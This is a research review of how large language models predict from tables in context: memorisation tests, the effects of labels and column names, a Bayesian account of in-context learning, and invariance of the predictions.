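A high score shows that the model has seen the table before, because the missing values are partly random. In the diabetes table, the missing value is a measure of family history with three decimals, which nobody could work out exactly from a patient's age and blood pressure. GPT-4 completed 243 of the 250 values, while guessing right one time in ten would give about 25.

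The number of rows a model completes correctly has to be judged against how predictable the table is. On FICO, a table of credit records, GPT-4 correctly completed a row in which every value was −9. The table contains many identical rows, so this was not evidence of memorisation.

A low score doesn't rule out that the model has seen the table before. The model may have stored rows that the prompt doesn't elicit, or it may have learned patterns in the table without being able to reproduce its rows. The older GPT-3.5 couldn't complete any rows of the California housing table. But when Bordt and colleagues gave it only the names of the dataset and its columns, it generated rows that weren't copies of the real ones but had columns correlated much as they are in the real data. Learning such patterns could also improve predictions, and the row completion test doesn't detect it.

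### More sensitive tests

Multiple-choice questions can detect weaker traces of a table. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, first ran the four recitation tests on six open models. None completed any rows of Adult, and the best completed 12 of 250 rows of Titanic. The researchers then asked models to choose a row's missing values from five options, or to pick the one real row out of five. On these questions, all six models in their final list showed signs of having seen Titanic and Adult, and most showed signs of having seen iris and a table of credit card defaults. The signs were generally stronger in larger models, so current chatbots may well retain traces of more public tables than GPT-4 did.

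The more sensitive test can also flag a model that has never seen the table. Silvestri and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing, which it could do by knowing that first-class tickets cost more than third-class ones. On Titanic, accuracy stayed fairly high when they drew each column's values independently, which suggests that part of the advantage came from knowing which values are common. Accuracy fell when they replaced the names and values with codes, but this doesn't establish that the models had seen the table, because the codes would also make general knowledge about ticket prices useless.

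Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect contamination but cannot rule it out. They found no sign of it for a table of mushrooms that has been public for decades.

If the training text is public, researchers can search it for the table. Gorla and Puduppully (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* for Tabula-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on about four million tables. They found some form of contamination in eight of the ten test tables on which the model scored highest.

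One of these tables, about women's employment, was in the training text in full, with the labels of all 753 rows. Some column names were slightly different, so a search for exact copies could have missed it. Another task was to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date. The search found none of that table's rows, but it found 844 records in unrelated tables that paired one of the dates with its weekday. The training text can therefore contain the answers even when a search finds none of the table's rows.

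Gorla and Puduppully searched only for the tables with the highest scores, so their figure of eight out of ten is not an estimate for tables in general. Outsiders also can't use the method to study GPT-4 or Claude, because the developers haven't published the training text.

### Whether memory changes the predictions

A model that can recite a table doesn't necessarily use this ability when it makes a prediction. To find out, Bordt and colleagues presented each table in four versions, always with 20 solved rows in the prompt:

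- *Original* keeps the values and column names from the file, and the prompt names the dataset.
- *Perturbed* changes digits so that numbers shift by about 1 percent, and replaces names and ID numbers with invented ones.
- *Task* also rewords the column names and categories, rounds the numbers and no longer names the dataset.
- *Statistical* calls the columns X1, X2 and so on, turns categories into numbers and rescales every column to the same mean and variance.

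The changes barely affect conventional methods, so a large change in a language model's accuracy must come from how it handles the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Public* | | | | |
| Titanic | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Wine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
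| Adult | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| *New or private* | | | | |
| ACS Income (census) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| ICU (hospital patients) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ACS Travel (census) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The result for Titanic is hard to explain without memorization. GPT-4 scored 0.96 on the original version, while logistic regression, a standard classification method, scored only 0.79. GPT-4 lost most of that lead when the researchers perturbed the data. On the new and private tables, perturbation had almost no effect.

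The effect is uneven, however. Perturbation lowered GPT-4's score by an average of four percentage points over the five public tables, but by only 1.5 points without Titanic. Being able to recite a table also evidently doesn't guarantee good predictions on it. On the diabetes table, GPT-4 could fill in nearly every missing family-history value, yet it predicted the diagnosis less accurately than logistic regression (0.74 against 0.78). GPT-3.5 completed 194 of 250 rows of Titanic but scored only 0.81 on the original version.

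Changed digits may not be the main reason for the fall on Titanic, because the perturbed version also replaced the passengers' names. Lists of the survivors' names are easy to find outside the dataset, so GPT-4 may have memorized either the table or the history of the shipwreck. In both cases it would have retrieved the answer instead of learning it from 20 rows.

The last column of the table shows that accuracy fell sharply in the statistical version, even on the new census tables. GPT-4 could not recite rows from those tables, so the fall can't be explained by memorised rows, but it could be explained by the loss of meaningful names and familiar units.

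### Withholding a class

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6 for memorisation in a different way. They removed every row of one class from the solved examples, then asked the model to classify rows of that class. With the iris dataset, for example, the prompt might contain only the species labelled 0 and 1, while the rows to classify belong to the species labelled 2. All eight conventional methods scored zero because they can only choose among the labels in their examples.

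Claude gave the missing label almost perfectly for the iris table and a breast cancer table, and to a large extent for the wine table and a banknote table. Garnelo and Czarnecki took this as direct evidence of memorisation and dropped all four tables from their main analysis.

A model could also score well by noticing that the new rows resemble none of the labelled groups and then working out which label is missing. Garnelo and Czarnecki's benchmark prompt makes the missing label easy to work out, because it states that labels are integers starting from 0 and mentions a class 0 and a class 1. The breast cancer table has two classes, so if every labelled row has the label 0, the obvious label for rows that look different is 1. With the iris table, a model that sees the labels 0 and 2 can infer that 1 is missing.

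The conventional methods can't serve as a control for this explanation because they can't output a label that is absent from their examples, however unusual a new row is.

Older models could already detect unusual rows. *Anomaly Detection of Tabular Data Using LLMs* (2024) gave GPT-4 unlabelled numbers from one column at a time and asked which were abnormal. Each row's score was the number of columns in which GPT-4 flagged its value. On a breast cancer table, a random abnormal row outscored a random normal one 98.7 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

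The four tables that Claude seemed to remember fit both explanations. Simple methods separate their classes easily, so the rows of a missing class should stand out. Three of the tables also come with the scikit-learn library, and many tutorials reproduce them. Garnelo and Czarnecki also ran the test on two synthetic tables and kept both in their analysis, presumably because Claude did not recover the missing class. These two tables are a weak control because they have 32 columns and their classes meet at a boundary instead of forming separate groups, so the withheld rows would be hard to recognise as different.

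A new synthetic table with a few well-separated groups would be a better control. If Claude named the missing class there too, the test would be measuring more than memory. Claude probably remembers iris, since several other models can recite much of it, but this test is the only evidence that it remembers the banknotes. If the test wrongly flags tables with clearly separated classes, dropping those tables removes some of the easiest ones and makes the model look worse than it is.

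Researchers who control the training can avoid this ambiguity. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) fine-tuned a tabular foundation model on some rows of a table and held out others. To test a row, they gave the model a copy of it with each possible label, so that the examples favoured no answer. They also compared the model's results with those from before fine-tuning, so that easy rows wouldn't count as memorised. They found moderate signs of memorisation in eight of ten tasks, but these signs largely disappeared under realistic training conditions.

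### Tables the model should not know

A common safeguard is to use tables released after the model's training cutoff. For instance, *FORESTLLM* (2026) includes two tables that became public after GPT-4o's cutoff in October 2023. The safeguard relies on the stated cutoff being correct, but *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) points out that developers may continue to train a model on newer material.

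Even careful researchers can end up testing a model on "new" tables that are older than its training cutoff. The version of GPT-4 that Bordt and colleagues used for their accuracy tests had training data up to December 2023, but one of their new tables, Spaceship Titanic, came out in 2022. They repeated the recitation tests with this version and found no memorised rows, though the model could give Spaceship Titanic's column names. They also built their new hospital table from data posted online in 2018. Later models may have seen any table that is new today, which makes it hard to compare models fairly over time.

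Even when a table is new to a model, the relations in it can be familiar, like the one between education and income in ACS Income. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) tested models on public tables with no solved rows in the prompt, and removing the column names and task description lowered accuracy considerably. The paper also made this comparison on six newer tables to limit the influence of memorisation. Using a table released after the model's training cutoff therefore helps to rule out recited rows, but the model can still draw on background knowledge.

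Private data have a similar weakness. Researchers must sign an agreement to download the FICO dataset, and Bordt and colleagues found no sign that either GPT model had memorised its rows. But both models could list its column names, which must have appeared in public somewhere. Using private tables also makes it harder for others to check a result.

A model given a synthetic table with neutral column names cannot rely on memorised rows or most of its background knowledge, and experimenters can generate a new table for every new model. However, these tests don't measure how well the model would do on real data, which often have errors, gaps and irregular relations that a generated table lacks.

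### GPT-5 on small public tables

These safeguards matter for a widely applicable claim by Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*. They tested GPT-5 and several other language models on small tables and concluded that the models are good at classification but poor at regression. Their classification results include these accuracies:

| Table (test rows) | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with more reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Logistic regression | TabPFN |
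|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (30) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Lupus patients (18) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Bankrupt companies (10) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The accuracies are all multiples of 1/30, 1/18 or 1/10, so the test sets had 30, 18 or 10 rows. With so few rows, small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one model is better than another. On iris, GPT-5 classified only one more flower correctly than logistic regression did, and a model that is right 75 percent of the time has a 6 percent chance of getting ten out of ten rows right.

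Pavlidis and colleagues did little to control for contamination. They rescaled every column to mean zero and the same variance, partly to make memorised values less useful, but they ran no memorisation tests and didn't choose any tables for being new. Rescaling hides the original digits but preserves the order of the values and the relative distances between rows. The column names also stayed in the prompt, and "petal length" is enough to identify iris. None of this proves that GPT-5 relied on memory. Iris is so easy that logistic regression classified 28 of the 30 flowers correctly, so a high score could come from either memory or learning.

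Contamination is a much smaller concern for the regression results, because memorised outputs should raise a score, not lower it. Pavlidis and colleagues scored regression with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average output. On a table of 442 diabetes patients (not the one used by Bordt and colleagues), the three language models with results scored between −1.41 and −0.17, against 0.45 for linear regression. The table is public and decades old, but the models evidently failed to retrieve its outputs.

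The regression results have other problems. On a table about servo motors, GPT-5 scored −0.21, but with more reasoning it scored 0.89, well above linear regression's 0.64. Several results are missing because the prompts were too long. For the third table, based on one of Friedman's functions, the conventional methods' scores are identical in every digit to their scores for the servo motors, which must be a copying error.

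Pavlidis and colleagues suggest that language models struggle with regression because they have to write precise numbers token by token. But Claude 3 Opus also wrote numbers token by token, and it nearly matched linear regression on Vacareanu and colleagues' synthetic functions. The number of columns is another possible reason. The diabetes and Friedman regression tables have ten input columns each, while the three classification tables have between four and six, so the comparison can't separate the effect of output type from that of column count.

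## What labels and column names contribute

Column names such as "education" and "income", and labels such as "positive" and "negative", can give a language model relevant background knowledge even when the table is new to it. To measure how much this knowledge contributes, experimenters change the labels or names and leave the rest of the prompt the same.

### Random and reversed labels

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave the examples random labels in a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, and performance barely fell. This suggested that the models learned little from how the examples paired inputs with labels. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the overall format mattered much more. Even random English words worked better as labels than no labels at all.

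Random labels are a weak test, however. In a task with two equally common classes, about half of the random labels are still correct, so the examples don't point consistently to any other rule. A learner that weighed the examples against its prior could reasonably keep the prior. Reversed labels are a stronger test because they follow a rule as consistently as correct labels do.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would score zero. With 16 examples per class, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing.

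They also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. In one of these tests, which was close to a tabular prompt, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and a hidden linear rule decided its label. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family was right 69 percent of the time. The smaller ones were right at most 59 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 test items.

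Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on nine text tasks. They gave each model as many examples as its context window could hold, and recorded its accuracy and the probability it assigned to the correct label. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always lowered this probability. For LLaMA-2-70B on film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-probability by 0.51, which is like multiplying the probability of the correct label by 0.6.

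The researchers also built a task that no model could have seen, which was to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of them. All but one of the models did better than guessing. When labels on familiar tasks were reversed, models learned to give the reversed answers more often than not, but with less confidence than they had with normal labels. As examples were added, this gap levelled off instead of closing.

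The three papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Min and colleagues used 16 examples, and Kossen and colleagues found that the effect of random labels grows with the number of examples. The effect is also stronger in larger models, and only one model in the 2022 experiments had more than 20 billion parameters. A model can also become much less confident in an answer without changing it, which accuracy doesn't measure. Lu and colleagues say that their results agree with the 2022 findings for models up to the largest GPT-3.

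The remaining dispute is about what counts as overriding a prior. Lu and colleagues considered a model successful if reversed labels pushed its accuracy well below 50 percent. Kossen and colleagues required it to become as confident with reversed labels as with normal ones. Large models meet only the first standard. The two papers' findings do conflict on small models, because Kossen and colleagues found that these also changed their predictions.

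### Outputs in a regression table

A language model can tell a good film review from a bad one without any examples, so such tasks leave little for the examples to teach. Predicting a number from a table usually depends more on the rows. Nafar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three public tables: students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, medical insurance costs and used car prices. They used up to three columns, 10, 30 or 100 solved rows, and four kinds of prompt:

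- *Named* gives the real column names and outputs.
- *Anonymised* calls the columns "Feature 1" and so on, and the output "Output".
- *Randomised* keeps the real names but replaces the outputs with random numbers that have a similar average and spread.
- *Direct question* gives the names and the average and spread of the outputs, but no solved rows.

Randomised outputs consistently gave the largest errors, and the errors grew with the number of rows. The models must therefore have used the outputs, but this does not show how well they used them. When outputs have no relation to the inputs, a good learner should predict their average, and its squared error would equal the variance of the true outputs. A learner that copied one of the random outputs would have twice that error.

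Models predicted better from anonymised prompts than from the direct question, and better than a rule that always predicts the average, so they learned something from the numbers alone. Real column names improved the predictions further, by a lot with 10 rows but hardly at all with 100. Unrelated names, such as "Married" in place of "Smoker Status", gave the same results as anonymous ones.

Column names did not help on the admissions table. In the direct-question test, the models mostly did no better on this table than predicting the average would, so they seem to have had little relevant knowledge to use when given the names.

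Nafar and colleagues propose a spectrum between learning and retrieval, on which adding examples moves a model towards learning and adding meaningful columns mainly moves it towards retrieval. They think random labels seemed harmless in 2022 because retrieval already worked so well on the tasks tested that it hid any learning.

Anonymising a prompt doesn't remove all background knowledge, because values can also identify a column. Admission test scores such as 311 and 104 are recognisable without the names GRE and TOEFL. Nafar and colleagues suspect that contamination affects even bare numbers, including those from the synthetic functions of Vacareanu and colleagues. They argue, for instance, that the wavy line is close to a straight one. This objection is weak, because Claude 3 Opus followed the waves. In the example from the earlier section, it answered 30.91 where the correct value was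 30.86, while a straight line gave 40.69.

### Twenty scientific tables

The most thorough test of column names so far is by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*. They used 20 tables from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and bike sharing. The tables have 4 to 30 input columns and numeric outputs. They tested three proprietary models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) and two open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). Each model received 0 to 100 solved rows and one row to predict, and had to answer with a number without reasoning first.

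Six of the tables became public after all five models' training cutoffs or release dates. Another eleven had never been public, although some of their measurements may have appeared elsewhere. The models are therefore unlikely to have produced most of the results by reciting rows memorized from training.

The table below gives the median R² across the 20 tables.

| Solved rows | Five models, correct names | Five models, no names | Claude Opus 4.5, no names | TabPFN |
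|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.4 | −21.9 | – |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 0.311 | 0.435 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.707 | 0.657 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.908 |

With five rows, correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 and improved the result in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and table. With 100 rows, they raised the median by only 0.04. Nafar and colleagues found the same pattern on far fewer tables and with much older models.

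When the models were given names but no rows, their predictions were worse than predicting the average. Wrong scale was only part of the problem, because even the best possible rescaling would have left the predictions explaining only about 11 percent of the variation in the outputs. A model that mainly retrieved answers should have done much better with no rows, so the accuracy at five rows must come from combining names with examples.

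Without names, the models as a group improved steadily but fell behind TabPFN from 25 rows on. Individual models differed widely, however. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were both ahead of TabPFN with 10 to 50 rows, although some of these leads were small. With 100 rows, both were slightly behind TabPFN but ahead of a tuned XGBoost, which scored 0.865.

This is strong evidence that current frozen models can fit relations in real tables from the values alone, although words in nine of the tables may have helped them. The anonymised prompts kept words such as "male" and "female", while conventional methods received arbitrary codes. Such words can matter a great deal. In two tables of tooth measurements, Ma and colleagues gave the models five rows with the real column names but coded categories, and R² was 0.46 and 0.48. Restoring the original words raised it to 0.82 in both.

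### Names attached to the wrong columns

Names might help for uninteresting reasons, such as making the prompt look more like ordinary text. Ma and colleagues tested this with five solved rows by breaking the match between names and values in several ways:

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but every column rescaled | 0.234 |
| Right table, wrong columns | 0.046 |
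| Taken from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

The rescaled version multiplied each column by its own secret factor, either between 5 and about 32 or the inverse of such a number. A column might still be named "height", but its values would no longer be plausible heights. Names kept about two thirds of their benefit, so most of that benefit doesn't come from knowing typical magnitudes.

Shuffling the names among the input columns removed nearly all the benefit. The little that remained came from the output's name, which was still correct. The models evidently used the names to work out what each column does.

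Wrong names did surprisingly little harm. A model that relied entirely on the names should have done worse with shuffled names than with none. Perhaps the models detected that the values didn't fit the names, or perhaps shuffling hurt on some tables and happened to help on others. When results were paired by table and model, there was no clear difference between using names from an unrelated field and using no names.

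Experiments need to include prompts without names, because a gap between correct and altered names could mean either that correct names help or that altered ones mislead. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) illustrates this with published results for TabLLM, which fine-tunes a language model on tables written as text. On a table of credit applicants, TabLLM scored 0.09 higher with correct names than with altered ones, but 0.13 lower than with the values alone. The values-only version also removed the sentence template, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names either.

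Ma and colleagues addressed the same difficulty with a second prompt format, in which every column had a code such as x1. Versions of this prompt differed only in a list of definitions, which gave either each column's real name or just its position. The real names raised the median R² by 0.305, close to the gain in the original format.

Access to column names is not enough for a method to benefit from them. CARTE, a neural network for tables that takes column names as input, gained at most 0.025 from them at any number of rows. Language models also gained little from the names in three tables whose columns are technical descriptions of molecules. The names in those tables convey little about the subject.

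Telling the models to pay attention to the column names, or to think about causes, made almost no difference. In a separate run, the researchers allowed the models up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. R² rose in only 49 of the 100 combinations of model and table, so reasoning at this length did not help overall.

The reasoning text showed what kind of knowledge the models used when they were given names. For the tooth tables, they wrote about incisors and molars. For soil, they used formulas from geotechnical engineering. Qwen3.5-397B averaged less than one specialist term per answer without names and about 17 with all of them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this text may not describe what the models do when they answer directly.

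### When the rows cannot settle the question

In a real table, the column names and the rows usually suggest the same relation, so we can't tell which of them a model's prediction is based on. Ma and colleagues separated the two effects using 25 textbook formulas, each with two inputs that play different roles.

One formula gives the deflection of a beam, which is how far it sags under a load. Depth matters much more than width, as anyone can check by trying to bend a ruler laid flat and then turned on its edge. If the load, length and material are fixed, the deflection is

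y = C / (width × depth³)

where C is a constant. Every solved row had equal width and depth. The rows then follow y = C / size⁴, which is equally consistent with a formula in which width is cubed instead. The numbers can show how deflection depends on size, but only the names can show which input matters more.

Suppose that C is 10⁸, with all lengths in millimetres. A beam of 100 by 100 then sags by 1 mm, and one of 200 by 200 sags by 0.0625 mm. For queries with unequal sides, the possible rules give different answers:

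| Rule | Width 100, depth 200 | Width 200, depth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth cubed (the real formula) | 0.125 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Width cubed | 0.5 mm | 0.125 mm |
| Both squared | 0.25 mm | 0.25 mm |

The relation score summarises a pair of such predictions. If ŷ is the model's prediction and f is the real formula, the score for inputs u and v is

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

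The score is 1 if the predictions follow the real formula, −1 if they follow the formula with the two roles swapped, and 0 if the order of the inputs makes no difference. For example, predictions of 0.2 mm and 0.4 mm give a score of log(1/2) / log(1/4) = 0.5.

Each task had three versions, one with correct column names, one with the two names swapped, and one with neutral descriptions such as "first geometric dimension". For the beam, the median score over the five models was 0.95 with correct names, −0.82 with swapped names and 0 with neutral descriptions. In all 25 tasks, scores were positive with correct names and negative with swapped names.

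Gemini 3 Flash typically came within 0.7 percent of the value that the names implied. For formulas like the one for the beam, it could not have retrieved this value, because the constant C was random and different in each version of the task. The model must have retrieved the form of the relation and estimated C from the rows, without writing out any steps.

### Rows that contradict the names

The researchers then chose 12 of the tasks and replaced some of the five solved rows with ones that contradicted the names. In the beam task, these rows had unequal sides, and their outputs came from the formula in which width is cubed. The median relation scores over the 12 tasks changed as follows:

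| Contradicting rows (of five) | Correct names | Neutral descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.68 |
| 5 | −0.24 | −0.86 |

With neutral descriptions, the predictions moved almost all the way to the relation in the rows. With correct names, they moved about as far but started out against that relation, so they ended only slightly in favour of it.

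To express how much the names still count, Ma and colleagues define the prior weight as

(T_names − T_neutral) / (1 − T_neutral)

This is the increase in score due to the names, divided by the gap between the neutral score and a perfect score of 1. It is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the model ignores the contradicting rows. With five contradicting rows, it is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86) = 0.33. Its average over one to five contradicting rows is 0.43.

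The prior weight varied greatly between formulas. It was 0.29 for the beam, where the score fell from 0.91 to −0.70. For the shear strength of soil it was 1.00, meaning the predictions still followed the textbook formula even when every row contradicted it.

The scores with neutral descriptions show a second limitation, unrelated to prior knowledge. When the models answer directly, they extract much less information from a few rows than those rows contain. In the beam task, one contradicting row should be almost enough to identify the rule. The four remaining rows determine the constant. A row with width 110 and depth 180 then differs from the real formula by a factor of (180/110)², or about 2.7, and fits the exchanged formula exactly. But the median score over all tasks was still zero with one contradicting row, and it took five to reach −0.86.

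### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

These results fit a Bayesian account of in-context learning, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which resembles the theory by Wies and colleagues from the first section. During pretraining, a model learns to infer what kind of text it is reading. When it later sees a prompt, it does the same with tasks. It considers many possible relations h, weighs them by how well they explain the examples, and averages their predictions:

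p(y | x, examples) = Σ p(y | x, h) p(h | examples)

p(h | examples) ∝ p(h) × p(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, h)

The term p(h) is the prior, and the product after it is the likelihood. In this account, column names change the prior, and solved rows contribute to the likelihood. Names should therefore matter most when there are few rows, as they did in the experiments.

The account is compatible with function fitting, since ridge regression and Gaussian process regression are both Bayesian methods with particular priors. Statisticians usually choose such priors for mathematical convenience, whereas a language model can have a different prior for beams than for house prices.

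Ma and colleagues tested the account with a simple "Bayesian observer" that allows only two relations, the real formula and the one with exchanged roles. It starts with some odds in favour of the real formula and divides them by a fixed factor for each row that contradicts it. If P is the resulting probability of the real formula, the observer's relation score is 2P − 1. The researchers fitted the starting odds and the factor to each model's predictions on prompts with 20 solved rows, of which 0 to 20 contradicted the real formula. They required the factor to be the same with names as with neutral descriptions.

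| Model | Starting probability of the real formula | Factor per contradicting row | Prior weight (five-row test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 | 1.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.04 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the starting odds are 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. Five contradicting rows would divide them by 1.52⁵, or about 8.1, which leaves odds of 1.4 and a predicted relation score of 0.17. The model's measured score with five rows was 0.13.

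The observer described four of the five models fairly well. The researchers fitted it to prompts with at most five contradicting rows and used it to predict the rest. The predicted and observed prior weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.997. A statistical test did not reject the observer for any model.

This is weaker support than it may seem. Each correlation uses only four points on a falling curve, so many other falling curves would also have correlated well. The predictions for individual tasks were often far off, with typical errors between 0.26 and 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factor for each row is also fitted to the model's behaviour instead of calculated from the data. An ideal Bayesian who believed the rows were accurate would use a far larger factor than 1.5, as the beam example shows. The models update the way Bayes' rule describes, but as if each row were very unreliable.

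The researchers also tested more strictly whether names change only the prior, as the account requires. They let the effect of each contradicting row (the logarithm of its factor) differ between prompts with and without names. They found no clear difference for four models. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the estimates were precise enough to rule out a ratio of more than 1.5 in either direction.

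DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception. Each contradicting row had 2.2 times as much effect with names as without them, and the observer's predictions of its prior weight were negatively correlated with the actual values. Ma and colleagues suggest that models with a small prior weight may be more suitable when new data are likely to depart from established knowledge. DeepSeek's results don't support this advice, because it also responded least to the rows when there were no names, and its predictions were typically 56 percent away from the values the names implied. It may have learned the formulas but be unable to apply them in a single step, which would give it a low prior weight without making it more responsive to new data.

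Learning and retrieval look more like two separate abilities, both of which tend to improve in better models, than two ends of a spectrum. On a spectrum, a model that relies more on one should rely less on the other, but the three models in the table with the strongest priors also responded most to each contradicting row. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they compared Google's PaLM models with versions trained further on instructions. The training made them better at learning arbitrary labels and also strengthened their tendency to use the usual ones.

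The effect of example order is harder to reconcile with a simple Bayesian account, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same product. When Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of examples with normal and reversed labels, the predictions favoured whichever kind came last. A Bayesian learner could behave like this if it expected the rule to change over time. That may be a sensible assumption for ordinary text, but it is a poor one for the rows of most tables.

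### Is relying on names a fault?

Every method of fitting a function needs some prior, and column names can supply one. In the beam task, a learner that ignored the names would have no basis for preferring the right answer. A benefit from names counts against function fitting only if fitting means using nothing except the numbers. That definition would also exclude a doctor who predicts blood pressure from a small table and expects it to rise with age.

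A good learner should therefore use meaningful names and rely on them less as it sees more rows. The language models did this on the 20 real tables.

In the soil task, relying on names is a fault. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the textbook formula even when all 20 rows contradicted it. If every row fits the formula with the two columns exchanged, the most likely explanation is that someone mislabelled the columns. Even a soil engineer who was certain of this law of soil mechanics would predict the next row from the pattern in the table. The models as a group could find that pattern when the descriptions were neutral, scoring −0.97 on this task with only five contradicting rows.

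A drop in accuracy without names, however, is weak evidence about whether a model can fit functions. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply when Bordt and colleagues removed the names and rescaled the columns, but their prompts had only 20 rows. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, names still raised R² by 0.24 at 10 rows and by 0.16 at 25. With so few rows, the loss mostly reflects how little information the table contains, a limitation shared by conventional methods, which never use the names.

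## Changes that should not matter, and inputs unlike the examples

A model can reasonably rely on meaningful column names, but a fitted function should not depend on neutral names such as "X0", the order of the rows and columns, or the format of the text. A method is invariant to a change if the change does not affect its predictions.

### What an invariance test can show

The invariance of least squares follows from its formula. If the matrix X has one row per example and y is the list of outputs, the coefficients are

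w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

XᵀX is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the rows, and Xᵀy is the sum of yᵢxᵢ. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the coefficients don't depend on the order of the rows. Rearranging the columns rearranges the coefficients in the same way, so every prediction stays the same.

A language model's predictions are not guaranteed to stay the same when the layout changes. If they do change, they depend on something other than the data, though they may still depend mostly on the data. We can think of each prediction as a fitted value plus an error that varies with the presentation, and the size of that error is what matters.

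The test results are informative only together with the model's accuracy, because a program that always answers zero is also invariant to every change.

### A linear function of ten columns

Liu and colleagues measured both accuracy and invariance on a task that should be easy:

y = β₁x₁ + … + β₁₀x₁₀ + noise

They drew the ten coefficients at random between 0 and 1 and kept them fixed. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs came from either a normal distribution or an exponential distribution, which gives only positive values and occasionally a large one. They generated 4,000 rows for training and 1,000 for testing.

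They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 10, 20 or 500 solved rows in the prompt, and also fine-tuned it on all 4,000. They trained the conventional methods on the 4,000 rows too. The table gives the mean absolute error:

| Method | Solved rows | Normal inputs | Exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the mean | 4,000 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt | 10 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
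| GPT-4o-mini, prompt | 20 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours (k-NN) | 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | 4,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Noise alone produces an average error of 0.08, so linear regression did as well as any method can.

With ten rows, GPT-4o-mini clearly learned something from the prompt. By a rough calculation, copying the output of the nearest row would be no better than predicting the mean, because rows with ten random inputs are far apart. But the model may not have learned much about the individual columns. For typical coefficients, a rule that gives all ten columns the same slope, estimated from the ten rows, would have an error of about 0.74 on normal inputs, lower than GPT-4o-mini's 0.92.

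The result for 500 rows is stronger evidence against the idea that the model fits a function. Least squares would need only 20 rows to reduce the error to about 0.12. On normal inputs, GPT-4o-mini did no better with 500 rows than with 10. On exponential inputs, it improved slightly between 10 and 20 rows and then stopped improving. Liu and colleagues mention this only briefly and concentrate on invariance, but gaining nothing from 490 extra rows is a more basic failure than a lack of invariance.

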